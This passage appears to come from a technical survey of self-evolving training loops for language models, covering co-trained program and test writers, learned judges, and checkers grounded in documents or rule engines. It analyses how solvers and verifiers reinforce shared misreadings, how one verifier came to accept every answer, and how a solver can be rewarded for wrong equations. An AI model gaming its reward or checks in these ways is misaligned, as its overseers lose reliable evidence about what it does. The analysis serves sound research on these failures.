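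Zhang and colleagues' test is also safer than GenEnv's target because it counts repeated attempts at the same house in a fixed simulator. A house with walls around the object can't pass, since two successes show that the agent can reach the object. The test would be less informative if a language model also wrote the scoring, because a task with a checker that is wrong at random could also produce two or three successes out of five.

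WEDGE repeats its diagnosis after training. Two of the three agents still had the same main weakness, but the third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a new one. A second round of training on targeted houses raised success by 0.2 to 1.2 points in the simulator that supplied those houses. Zhang and colleagues tested two of the agents in another simulator, where the gains were 0.7 and 2.0 points. With only two rounds and gains this small, we can't learn much from these experiments about the value of frequent updates.

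*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to work as a courier in simulated cities. After every 200 training attempts, it uses fixed test tasks to measure how well the agent obeys traffic signals, gets around obstacles and plans several orders. Because the test tasks don't change, a lower score means that the agent got worse, not that the tasks got harder. The agent then practices its weakest skills more, but 30% of its training tasks still come from the original mix, which should help it keep what it already knew. After 100 updates, the agent earned 18% more than one trained on the original mix alone and 10% more than one that followed a fixed curriculum.

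### Making tasks easier as well as harder

WEDGE discards a house that the agent can't yet handle, even though a simpler version might be useful. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites such tasks instead. It produces computer-terminal tasks, each with a reference solution and tests. If the agent passes a task more than half the time, a language model makes it harder. If the agent passes it sometimes, but no more than half the time, the model keeps the difficulty about the same and changes the subject or tools. If the agent never passes but gets part of the way, the model makes the task easier.

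Shen and colleagues measured how SETA's changes to task difficulty affected the pass rate of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. For the 505 tasks SETA tried to make easier, the median pass rate rose from 6% to 38%. For the 143 it tried to make harder, the median fell from 83% to 69%. The pass rate moved in the intended direction for 77% of the easier versions but only 60% of the harder ones, so asking for a harder task does not reliably produce one.

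Some of both shifts may be regression to the mean. If the agent failed a task every time, it may have been unlucky, and it would then tend to do better on a second test even if the task stayed the same. Rerunning the unchanged tasks would show how much of the shift came from the rewriting.

Making tasks easier creates a new problem, because a task that nobody solves may be broken rather than hard. SETA checks that the reference solution passes the tests and that doing nothing fails them. But the same model writes the solution and the tests, so both can rely on a requirement missing from the instructions, such as a particular file name. When every attempt at a task fails, another model reads the instructions, the tests and the agent's logs to decide whether the task is flawed. This review found 94 flawed tasks, about 2% of the total.

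That review misses flawed tasks that the agent sometimes passes. If the agent guesses the unstated file name half the time, the task has a solve rate of 0.5 and looks ideal. Training on SETA's tasks raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark to 12%, 3.3 times its original score. The training used the full collection of 4,567 tasks, of which 3,255 were new rather than rewritten, so the result doesn't show how much the changes in difficulty helped.

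### Raising difficulty without the agent's failures

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generator shouldn't depend on the current agent's failures. An agent can fail only in situations it reaches, so its failures mostly suggest variations on tasks it has already seen. It also fails less often as it improves, which leaves the generator with less to work from.

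They define difficulty without reference to the agent. A solution is a series of L steps, and each step applies a skill in some situation:

difficulty = sum over the steps of [−log P(situation) − log P(skill | situation)]

The probabilities describe how common each situation and skill is in general, not how likely the agent is to use them. With logarithms to base 2, a five-step task in which every situation and skill has a probability of one half has a difficulty of 10 bits. Adding a similar step raises the difficulty to 12 bits, and so does replacing one skill with another that people use in only one of eight such situations. A language model therefore makes tasks harder by adding steps or by introducing a rarer situation or skill. It chooses among these changes at random, so the formula motivates the method but isn't used to measure the difficulty of each new task.

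Fan and colleagues started with 500 tasks and applied up to 15 such changes in a row. They tested three strong models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the resulting tasks. All three models' pass rates fell to zero with all but the smallest changes. They then trained two Qwen models and compared the results with those of a method that analysed the agent's failures after every 50 training steps and wrote new tasks based on those failures.

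| Best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks made harder without the agent's attempts | 71.5 | 64.9 |
| Tasks based on the agent's failures | 62.9 | 55.1 |
| Several failed tasks combined into one | 60.0 | 52.8 |

The gaps of 8.6 and 9.8 points are large, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the tasks in every case. But the competing method's tasks could be up to 50 training steps out of date, so a generator that adapts more often might do better. The comparison doesn't include GenEnv, whose generator also learns.

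Fan and colleagues still use the current agent's attempts to decide when to train on each task. Training on a random mix of easy and hard versions wasted many attempts on tasks the agent always failed, so their scheduler starts with the earliest version and moves on only when the agent succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts. Zhang and colleagues also use the agent's success rate to choose when to train on an environment, so the two groups' disagreement is about how to create environments. Their experiments can't settle it, because one group studied navigation and the other terminal work. The scheduler may also account for part of Fan and colleagues' gain, so a fair comparison would use it with tasks created by each method.

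The scheduler doesn't skip tasks, so a broken task that the agent can't pass blocks every harder version after it. It doesn't return to earlier versions either, so it won't restore a skill that the agent has lost and later versions no longer require.

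## Answers and checks that learn from each other: code with unit tests, solvers with judges

In SETA, the same model writes the reference solution and the tests, so both can contain the same mistake. Some systems also train the checker. One model learns to write tests or score answers, and another model, or the same one, learns to produce answers that do well on those checks. An improving checker can still provide useful training feedback when the old checks have become too easy for the solver. But if the solver and the checker make the same mistake, the checker accepts it, and training can reinforce it in both.

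### Programs and tests that share a misreading

A unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return. In Absolute Zero's prediction tasks, whatever a program returns is the right answer by definition. But when the task is to write a program that fits a description in words, someone has to work out the expected outputs from the description. Running the code then shows only whether the program and the test agree.

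Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to n that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. A model writes four programs and four tests. Three of the programs and two of the tests leave out the condition "but not both".

| Test: input and expected output | Is the expected output right? | Three programs with the misreading | Correct program | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 5 | Yes | Pass | Pass | 4 of 4 |
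| 15 → 7 | No | Pass | Fail | 3 of 4 |
| 30 → 14 | No | Pass | Fail | 3 of 4 |
| 100 → 41 | Yes | Fail | Pass | 1 of 4 |

Each wrong program passes three tests, and the correct program passes two. If programs earn a reward for every test they pass, GRPO gives the wrong programs an advantage of +0.58 and the correct one −1.73. If tests earn a reward for every program that passes them, the last test gets the lowest advantage, −1.61, because three of the four programs fail it, even though it is the only test that exposes the misreading. The update makes the misreading more common in both programs and tests.

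### How accurate the tests need to be

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive a condition for when generated tests rank correct programs above wrong ones. Their system, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. The derivation assumes that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. It uses three quantities:

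- a, the share of generated tests with the right expected output
- b, the chance that a wrong program passes a right test
- c, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test

Compare a correct program with a wrong one on a single test. The correct program gains a point on the wrong one when the test is right and the wrong program fails it, which happens with probability a(1 − b). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program passes, which happens with probability (1 − a)c. Its average lead per test is therefore

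μ = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)c

Adding tests makes it almost certain that the correct program finishes ahead if μ is positive, or that the wrong program does if μ is negative. For μ to be positive, the share of right tests, a, must exceed c/(1 − b + c).

In the example, half the tests are right, and wrong programs pass one of the two right tests and both wrong ones. The correct program's lead is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.25 per test, which matches the one-point deficit over four tests. At these pass rates, more than two-thirds of the tests would have to be right for the correct program to score higher.

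The requirement is usually much lower, because a wrong program rarely happens to match a wrong expected output. In one of CURE's experiments, b was 36.5% and c was 9.1% after training, so only 12.5% of the tests would have to be right. But these values of b and c are averages over many tasks, and the condition has to hold for each task separately. An average of 9.1% could mean that wrong programs pass every wrong test in one task out of eleven and none in the other ten. In that task, 61% of the tests would have to be right.

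The proof also gives a minimum probability that the correct program wins with m tests, 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). This minimum is weak for the 16 tests that CURE generates, since it is only 27% even with a comfortable lead of μ = 0.4.

### CURE's reward and its trusted tests

For each task, CURE's model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. Each task also comes with trusted tests from the dataset. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, so the generated tests don't affect it. The trusted tests also decide which programs count as correct when CURE scores a generated test:

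- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- Otherwise, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the trusted tests correctly identify the one good program in the example. The two tests with the misreading then score −3 each, the easy test scores 0, and the test that looked defective scores +3. This reverses the judgment that agreement alone would give.

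This depends on the trusted tests covering the relevant cases. If they used only inputs below 15, where the two readings give the same count, all four programs would count as correct and every generated test would earn 0. The rule also needs at least one correct program, because without one it can't distinguish a hard test from a wrong test that every program fails.

CURE therefore isn't a closed loop, even though it uses no reference programs. Information passes from the programs to the tests, but a generated test can influence the programs only indirectly, through the weights the two roles share.

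Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 7B and a 14B model on 4,500 competition problems and tested them on five collections of coding tasks. Averaged over the two models, the accuracy of generated tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of single programs by 5.3. Choosing, from 16 programs, the one that passed the most generated tests succeeded 9.0 points more often than before training. A simpler reward gave a test 1 if every correct program passed it and 0 otherwise. It worked less well because easy tests can also score 1. With that reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones.

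In another experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues took a 4B model already trained with CURE and used the tests it wrote as the only reward for training a 14B model. Over 150 steps, the 14B model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. But the 4B model had itself been trained on trusted tests, and it stayed frozen, so the 14B model's mistakes couldn't change the tests. The researchers suggest training without any labelled data as a next step, where nothing would correct a misreading shared by the code and the tests.

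### Code-A1: separate models with opposed rewards

A test writer that can see a program can target its weaknesses. It can also write tests that the program is sure to pass, and it has an incentive to do so if the same model is rewarded for passing. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this incentive by training two models with opposed rewards, both starting from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the test model gets a higher reward when they fail.

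Opposed rewards discourage false agreement, since a test that shares the program's misreading doesn't make the program fail. But they also encourage wrong tests that make correct programs fail. In the example, a test that expects 0 for an input of 100 would fail all four programs, including the correct one.

Code-A1 prevents this with a reference solution for every task. It runs each generated input through the reference and replaces a wrong expected output with the right one. In the example, 15 → 7 becomes 15 → 6 and 30 → 14 becomes 30 → 12. The correct program now passes all four tests, and the wrong programs pass only one. Half of the test model's reward depends on the share of its tests that were valid before correction, so each wrong prediction lowers its reward.

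The other half depends on whether the new tests are harder than the old ones. For each task, Code-A1 keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, and compares the current program's pass rate on those tests with its pass rate on the new ones. The code model also has to pass the stored tests, so it can't earn a high reward by fixing one bug and bringing back another.

| Average coding score | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
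|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Fixed human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model writes programs and tests | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 beat the single model by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. Unlike Code-A1's test model, the single model couldn't see the programs when it wrote tests, so the gain could come from separate weights, from seeing the code, or from both. Another run suggests that seeing the code matters more. When the 1.5B test model couldn't see the programs, the code model scored 55.00, slightly below the single model. The reported comparisons don't include a single model that sees the programs, so they don't show how strongly such a model would tend to write easy tests.

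A test-writing model that is given the code can find bugs that fixed tests miss. In one task, a program had to find all distinct sets of three numbers with a given sum. It passed all the human-written tests but sometimes listed the same set twice. After training, the test-writing model wrote inputs with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

The method depends heavily on the reference solutions. On a separate benchmark, only 27% to 37% of the tests written by the trained test models were right. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that agreement among several programs might replace the reference solutions. In the example, however, three of the four programs agree on the misreading.

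### CoSPlay: looking for false agreement

In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to improve programs and tests together without trusted tests or reference solutions. For each new problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests and revises both for up to five rounds, without further training.

The model first lists possible solutions and the ways in which each could go wrong, and half of the test inputs come from these lists. It then works out the expected output four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three of the results agree. Each round of revision has four steps:

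1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Find the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass. Show the model this test and the programs that pass it, and have it write a different test.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass. Have the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that all programs pass or all fail.

The second step is meant to catch a wrong test that agrees with a wrong program because both reflect the same misreading of the problem. If no other program reflects that misreading, few programs pass the test, and CoSPlay replaces it before using it to guide repairs. When most of the programs reflect the misreading, the same rule can discard correct tests. In the example, the second step would discard 100 → 41, the test that exposes the error. The third step would then select one of the wrong tests and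 ask the model to "repair" the only correct program.

The agreement check on expected outputs has the same weakness. If the model misreads the task 60% of the time, always giving the same wrong output, and otherwise gives the right one, at least three of four results agree on the wrong output 48% of the time and on the right output 18% of the time. So 73% of the tests that pass the check are wrong.

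Hu and colleagues derive that pass counts favour right tests when the share of correct programs exceeds (c − b)/(1 + c − b), with b and c as before. They argue that this condition is easy to satisfy because a wrong program usually passes more right tests than wrong ones. CURE's averages of 36.5% and 9.1% support that. But in the example, b is 0.5 and c is 1, so more than a third of the programs would have to be correct, and only a quarter are.

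On average, the method works well. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chosen program was correct for 33.2% of problems, compared with 22.1% when the same model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests without revising them. CURE's trained 7B model scored 32.9%, and adding CoSPlay raised that to 38.6%. Correct tests and correct programs both tended to have higher pass counts than incorrect ones, as the derivation predicts for most problems.

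The share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, while the share of correct programs rose only from 19.0% to 23.3%. Tests can become more accurate because the model replaces hard cases with ones whose output it can easily work out. On problems from the competition site Codeforces, 85% of the final tests were correct, but only 6.8% of the programs were. The tests still became more useful overall. When they were used to choose among programs from the original model, the chosen program was correct 31.9% of the time, up from 22.1%.

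A training method could use CoSPlay's agreement check and its ideas for finding likely bugs to produce better tests. Its evidence that pass counts track correctness applies less well to training. At test time, a misreading shared by the programs and tests spoils only one problem, because the model doesn't change. If training rewarded high pass counts, the model would become more likely to repeat the misreading in programs and tests for later problems. Training on pass counts could therefore weaken their relation to correctness.

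### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose a model reads a certain kind of task correctly with probability q, whether it is writing a program or a test. Consider only inputs for which the right reading and the misreading give different outputs. A program and a test agree if both use the right reading or both use the misreading, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The formula gives the same result when the model is right 90% of the time as when it is wrong 90% of the time.

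| Correct readings before training | Correct readings after training | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 52% | 82% |
| 40% | 10% | 52% | 82% |

In both rows, rewarding agreement would push the model in the direction shown. A correct program passes a test with probability q and a wrong program passes with probability 1 − q, so training reinforces whichever reading is more common at the start, just as R-Zero's vote reinforces the leading answer. Pass rates, average rewards and output consistency would rise in both rows, so only a comparison with something outside the loop, such as a trusted test, could show that accuracy had risen in one and fallen in the other.

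Shafayat and colleagues found this split between reward and accuracy in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained models on existing mathematics problems and rewarded each attempt for matching the model's majority answer. Accuracy rose at first, roughly as it did when they trained on the true answers. With longer training, the models kept earning high rewards while their accuracy collapsed, and they eventually gave the same answer to every question.

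The set of problems was fixed, so invalid questions from a changing proposer can't explain that collapse. A model that answers "1" to every problem earns the maximum reward because its agreement rate is 100%, but its accuracy is just the share of problems whose answer is 1.

This outcome is worse than the entrenched mistakes that the analysis of a single question predicts. If the model kept its leading answer to each question, it would still solve the ones where that answer was right. When it gives the same answer to every question, it gets those wrong too. This likely happens because one network answers all the questions, so a habit that raises agreement on many of them can spread to the rest.

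### A verifier that accepted everything

Similarly, SPELL's verifier came to label every output correct when it learned only from its own majority votes. The votes alone don't fully explain this, because a verifier that usually rejects a certain kind of wrong answer would have a majority vote for rejection and should become stricter about it.

The solver probably helps make the verifier more lenient. It earns rewards for answers that the verifier accepts, so it produces more of them. Suppose the verifier's majority vote accepts 70% of the answers in one round and 95% in a later one, after the solver has adapted. A verifier that marked every answer correct without reading it would match the majority 70% of the time in the first round and 95% in the later one. As the solver gets more answers accepted, the verifier gains less from looking for mistakes. A more lenient verifier then lets the solver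 earn rewards with worse answers.

Once the verifier accepts everything, the loop can't recover by itself. The solver's attempts all earn the same reward, and so do the verifier's unanimous votes, so neither role gets a training signal. The solver appears to have mastered every task to anyone who looks only at these rewards.

SPELL corrects the verifier with a fixed rule that checks its verdicts on questions with definite answers. If the verifier accepted every answer, the rule would expose this whenever the solver got such a question wrong. The rule can't check verdicts on open-ended questions, so there the method relies on the verifier applying what it learned from the questions with definite answers.

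### J-Zero: a judge trained on ready-made preferences

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge for tasks such as creative writing and advice, where no rule can check the answer. A proposer writes tasks, a solver answers them, and the judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The solver is rewarded for high scores and the proposer for tasks on which the solver scores badly.

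The judge then learns from pairs of answers, one labelled better than the other. If the judge chose the labels itself, training would reinforce its biases, as it did with SPELL's verifier. J-Zero instead sets the labels according to how it produced the answers:

- **Role pairs.** The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks.
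- **Decomposition pairs.** The proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

For each pair, the loss is −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are the judge's unscaled scores for the answers labelled better and worse, and σ turns their difference into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the judge gives them 2 and 1, but rises to 1.31 if it gives them 1 and 2, in which case the update moves the scores towards the labelled order.

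Chu and colleagues checked the labels by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop, judge which answer in each pair was better. Its judgments matched 87.9% of the role labels at first and about 66% later. For decomposition labels, the match was only 21.1% in the first round and stayed below 50% through the third, then rose to between 70% and 80%. Splitting a task helps only if the solver can answer the parts and the proposer can combine them.

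Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always has a usable signal, because role pairs are reliable early and decomposition pairs are reliable later. But J-Zero trains on both kinds together, with no way to identify which is reliable at a given time. Assuming each task supplies one pair of each kind, only about 55% of the first-round labels were right by Claude's standard, barely better than chance.

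J-Zero attributes the decline in the role labels to harder tasks, which neither model answers well. Invalid tasks would have the same effect, and J-Zero checks only that tasks have the right format and don't repeat one another's wording.

### How independent the judge's labels are

J-Zero labels each pair without using the judge's score for it, but the labels still depend on the judge's earlier scores. Suppose the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The solver learns to write longer answers, while the proposer doesn't. The role pairs then label the longer answer as better, and the judge learns to favor length even more. If the longer answers are no more accurate, the judge and solver are reinforcing each other's errors as before, though less directly.

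The proposer and solver also start from the same base model, so they share many mistakes. If both answer 47 to the counting question, the judge can't learn from a role pair that 41 is right. One answer is still labeled "better", perhaps only because it is more neatly written. Splitting the task helps only if it leads the solver to account for the missed condition.

The proposer and solver start as Qwen3 models, while the judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model built on Meta's Llama and already trained on a large collection of preferences. J-Zero generates its own tasks and pairs, but it has outside information about good answers from the beginning. That makes shared errors less likely than in a system where one model plays all three roles.

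Chu and colleagues also ran J-Zero with a frozen judge, which shows how much training the judge added.

| Average score, 4B model | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge trained on role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Judge trained on decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

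The full system improved for ten rounds, while the version with the frozen judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. On tests with checkable answers, training the judge accounted for 1.66 of the 9.47 points gained. On open-ended tests, it accounted for 4.44 of 11.23. Other language models score the open-ended answers, so part of that larger gain could come from a style that such models score highly. The gain on checkable tests is smaller but is better evidence that the answers improved.

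Decomposition pairs alone did slightly better than role pairs alone, although most of their early labels disagreed with Claude's preferences. Those labels may have mattered little, or Claude's preferences may be a poor measure of what the judge needed to learn. The difference is also small enough to be noise.

The trained judge also improved on RM-Bench, whose preference pairs come from outside the loop. This is evidence that it didn't learn only the solver's habits, at least over ten rounds and with a judge that started out good. Chu and colleagues leave for future work a version in which one base model fills all three roles. It would be useful to test that version's judge after every round on a set that includes pairs in which the more polished answer is wrong, with labels from people or an answer key. If the judge came to prefer the polished answers in those pairs while agreeing more with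 J-Zero's own labels, the labels would be passing on a bias toward polish.

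## Loops given outside evidence: documents, exact checkers and reference answers

Agreement between a solver and its checker can't reveal a mistake they share. Some loops therefore use evidence that neither can alter. SPELL applies a fixed rule to definite answers, and Absolute Zero runs code. Other loops use documents, a field's written rules, optimisation software, correct answers or a model from outside the loop.

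### Questions written from documents

SPICE (October 2025) gives the proposer a document and has it write a question and an answer from the text. The solver must then answer without the document.

Suppose the document is a textbook page that works out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. The proposer only has to find the answer, 41, on the page, so it can correctly label a question that it would usually get wrong without the page. If five of the solver's eight attempts give 47, all five are marked wrong, whereas R-Zero's majority vote would have made 47 the label.

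The proposer can still misread the page. If it copies 6 (the count of numbers divisible by both) as the answer, the solver's attempts will probably all fail and the solver will learn nothing from the task. Copying 41 but leaving "but not both" out of the question does more harm. The right answer is then 47, and training penalises attempts that give 47 whenever another attempt happens to give 41.

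Documents also affect how varied the questions are. R-Zero's proposer starts every question from the same instructions, so the topic depends on the proposer's own tendencies. For a proposer given a new document each time, the topic depends largely on the document. The proposer could still ask the same kind of question about every text, such as one about a percentage change, and subjects that are rare in the collection will be rare in training. A false or outdated claim in a document becomes a label that nothing else in the loop checks.

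SPICE reports larger gains with documents than without them. This supports the use of documents, but the gains could come from better labels, greater variety or new facts from the text. One way to separate these explanations would be to keep the questions written from documents but label them by majority vote.

### How much is lost without correct answers

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model loses by judging its own answers. They supplied the problems, so invalid or repetitive questions from a proposer can't explain the results.

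Most of the experiments used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights". The only assignment that fits is that A is a knight and B is a knave. Each added person doubles the number of possible assignments, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight, so the number of people sets the difficulty.

In the single-round method, the model writes several answers to each puzzle and then judges each answer several times. With a threshold of 0.6, an answer counts as right if at least 60% of the judgements approve it and as wrong if at least 60% reject it. The method discards all other answers. Like taking more votes in R-Zero, raising the threshold removes chance errors but not consistent mistakes. The model is then trained on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the one judged right relative to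 the one judged wrong. For comparison, Qi and colleagues trained the same way with labels from the puzzles' true solutions.

The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training puzzles | Labels from the model's own judgements | Labels from true solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 2–3 people | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8 | 53.3 |

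In Qi and colleagues' results, self-training trailed training on true solutions by 5.9 points after one stage of each and 8.5 points after two. Both times, it achieved about 62% of the gain from true solutions. The paper describes a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points, but the 13-point figure compares one stage of self-training with two stages of training on true solutions.

Repeating the method on the same puzzles helped less. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds in the third and last round, and scores ranged from 40.4 to 44.1. Averaged over the thresholds, scores were 39.6 after one round, 42.2 after two and 42.4 after three. Picking the best threshold requires a test with known answers, which a closed loop doesn't have.

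The order of the stages mattered more. A model that first trained on its own judgements and then on true solutions to the harder puzzles scored 53.3, the same as one that used true solutions throughout, so the errors from the first stage did not visibly lower the final score. In the reverse order, the model scored 46.6 after the first stage and between 45.4 and 48.0 after the second. True solutions were therefore most useful late, on the harder puzzles, where the model's own judgements could add little.

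In one case, the multi-turn method nearly closed the gap with training on true solutions. In this method, the model criticises and revises its answer, and each training pair consists of an answer it judged wrong and a revision it judged right. The 12B model scored 47.5 before training, 52.8 after training with this method, and 53.6 after training on true solutions. However, the run with true solutions used only one stage and no revisions. A second stage of true solutions raised the 4B model's score by another 6.7 points, so the 12B model may also be able to score above 53.6 with a second stage.

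Smaller models benefited less from revision, which brought the 4B model to 42.2 and left the 1B model at its original score of 7.8. The single-round method made the 1B model worse at three of the four thresholds. Training on true solutions raised its score to 12.5, so the model could learn the task, but its own judgements were too poor for it to learn from.

Self-training also left the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts largely unchanged. As with Absolute Zero, it seems to have raised the likelihood of answers the model could already find. The gains on ordinary mathematics problems were small. After training on 20,000 problems from a public collection, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on one test and 2.9 on another, and lost 0.2 on a third. The collection includes proofs and other open-ended problems without checkable answers, so the model could not be trained on it with true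 solutions.

### CoEvo and a fixed set of rules

A program can sometimes replace reference answers. *CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) trains a model to trace problems to their causes in building ventilation systems, medicine and law. In each field, a rule engine (a program that applies a fixed list of written rules) checks the tasks and each step of every solution.

Suppose a ventilation system blows air that is too cold. The proposer starts from a cause, such as a stuck valve, and builds a chain of effects from it, in which the valve makes a coil cold and the coil cools the air. The engine accepts the case only if the resulting observations point to that one cause. Fixed templates then turn the observations into text, and another program checks that the text includes every observation and doesn't reveal the cause.

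The solver sees only the text and makes several attempts to work backwards. For each step, the engine returns "pass", "violation" or "abstention", and an abstention receives no reward. If two attempts contradict each other, the model has to name a fact about the case that would settle the dispute, and the engine looks it up. The model's disagreements therefore determine which steps get a closer check, but not which attempt is right. The solver's reward combines the correctness of the conclusion, the validity of the steps and the results of these disputes.

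Disagreement between attempts was a good indicator of errors. The engine found mistakes in 42.5% to 46.1% of the steps where the attempts disagreed, and in 7.2% to 10.6% of comparable steps where they agreed.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way produced fully valid chains in 82.1% of cases, averaged over the three fields, up from 26.3% before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no special training for these tasks, did so in 71.4% of cases. The two models reached the right conclusion about equally often, at 87.7% and 87.3%.

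Variants of the system tested on ventilation faults show which parts mattered.

| Variant | Valid chains | Right conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| A trained model judges the steps | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| Real cases, no proposer | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| Reward only for the conclusion | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Frozen proposer | 83.4 | 90.6 |
| The model's own votes replace the engine | 78.8 | 87.0 |

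Zhang and colleagues also trained a model without the engine and rewarded it only for its conclusions. It reached the right conclusion in 79.7% of ventilation cases, but only 37.9% of its chains were valid. They attribute this to the reward, but the table suggests that the reward was only part of the cause, because rewarding only the conclusion with the rest of CoEvo in place still gave 83.9% valid chains. The model without the engine also had no proposer and nothing to certify its tasks, and those differences probably account for most of the gap.

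The engine can't detect a fault that its rules leave out. Suppose a broken sensor can also report cold air, but nobody wrote a rule for that. The engine will then certify the stuck valve as the only possible cause, and training will teach the solver to ignore the sensor as a possible cause. Zhang and colleagues note that their engines check agreement with the benchmark's own knowledge base, not with real medicine or law.

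They tested this dependence in several ways. With only half of the rules available in training, the share of valid chains fell to 85.6%, a moderate drop. Experts who didn't know which method had produced a chain agreed with 89.7% to 93% of the automatic verdicts. Rescoring the clinical test with a scorer built from a separate medical database changed the result by only 1.1 points. These checks make it unlikely that the large gains come only from learning one engine's quirks. But the scoring has an error rate of several percent, so small differences, such as CoEvo's 1.1-point lead over Claude in law, are hard to interpret.

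### OPT-Zero and stories that don't match their equations

CoEvo's templates guarantee that the text describes the case the engine checked. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPT-Zero, a system that trains a model to turn practical planning problems into equations. Its proposer writes the text freely, which allows more varied problems but loses CoEvo's guarantee.

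The proposer writes a story, the equations that represent it and code to solve them. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, finds the best value that satisfies the equations, and this becomes the stored answer. The solver sees only the story. It writes its own equations and code, and each earns most of its reward if the result is within 1% of the stored answer.

In an early story from OPT-Zero, a factory makes products A and B. A unit of A earns $5 and needs 2 units of material and 4 hours of labour. A unit of B earns $4 and needs 3 units of material and 2 hours. With 120 units of material and 100 hours, the factory can earn at most $177.50 if it can make fractions of a unit.

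Now suppose the story also limits the factory to at most twice as many units of B as of A, but the proposer writes this backwards, as A ≤ 2B instead of B ≤ 2A. The backwards rule doesn't affect the best plan, so Gurobi solves the proposer's equations correctly and returns $177.50. The correct answer to the story is $162.50.

| Solver's reading of the rule | Attempts | Its answer | Matches the stored answer | Advantage |
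|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ≤ 2A, as the story states | 5 | $162.50 | No | −0.77 |
| A ≤ 2B, backwards | 3 | $177.50 | Yes | +1.29 |

The update then teaches the solver to read such rules backwards. OPT-Zero instructs the proposer to make the story match the equations exactly, and it discards problems that the solver always or never gets right. The filter would have removed this problem if none of the solver's attempts had repeated the proposer's mistake. But the proposer and solver share weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes some of the time, and the filter keeps those cases.

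Comparing only the final value can also hide errors. If the factory has to make whole units, the best plan earns $176, which is within 1% of $177.50. Both readings therefore get the full reward, so the solver can't learn from it which one is correct. In a later story, a company has 100 units of delivery resources and may run at most 20 routes, none of which needs more than 4 units. The routes can never use more than 80 units, so a solver that overlooks the resource limit still gets the right answer. OPT-Zero's reward for the proposer favours more constraints, up to a changing target, and penalises exact duplicates but not redundant limits like this one.

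These weaknesses didn't prevent learning. OPT-Zero solved 90.3% of 1,492 test problems that optimisation specialists inspected, while the best method trained on existing data solved 90.4%. When the proposer received no training, the score was 84.3%. The tests also compare final values, with a tolerance of 5%, so some of the successes may come from wrong equations. Checking a sample of stories against their equations by hand would show how common mismatches are.

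### A supervisor from outside the loop

A language model can read a story and compare it with the equations, which Gurobi can't do. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model as a supervisor to Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, receives statistics on how many attempts passed and comments on the proposed tasks, the solver's reasoning and its outputs. It is allowed to point out a problem but not to supply the answer. A summary of its comments goes into the instructions for the next training step.

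ANCHOR does not change how the loop scores answers. If R-Zero's vote picks 47, the attempts that gave 47 still earn the reward, and the supervisor can only influence what the model writes next. As one would expect from this, the supervisor had little overall effect on the mathematics average. Across six models, it changed that average by between −1.8 and +1.9 points, and the mean change was close to zero.

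The effects on safety were larger, especially for R-Zero.

| R-Zero, 8B model | Mathematics average | Successful harmful requests | Shortcuts resisted, out of 41 cases |
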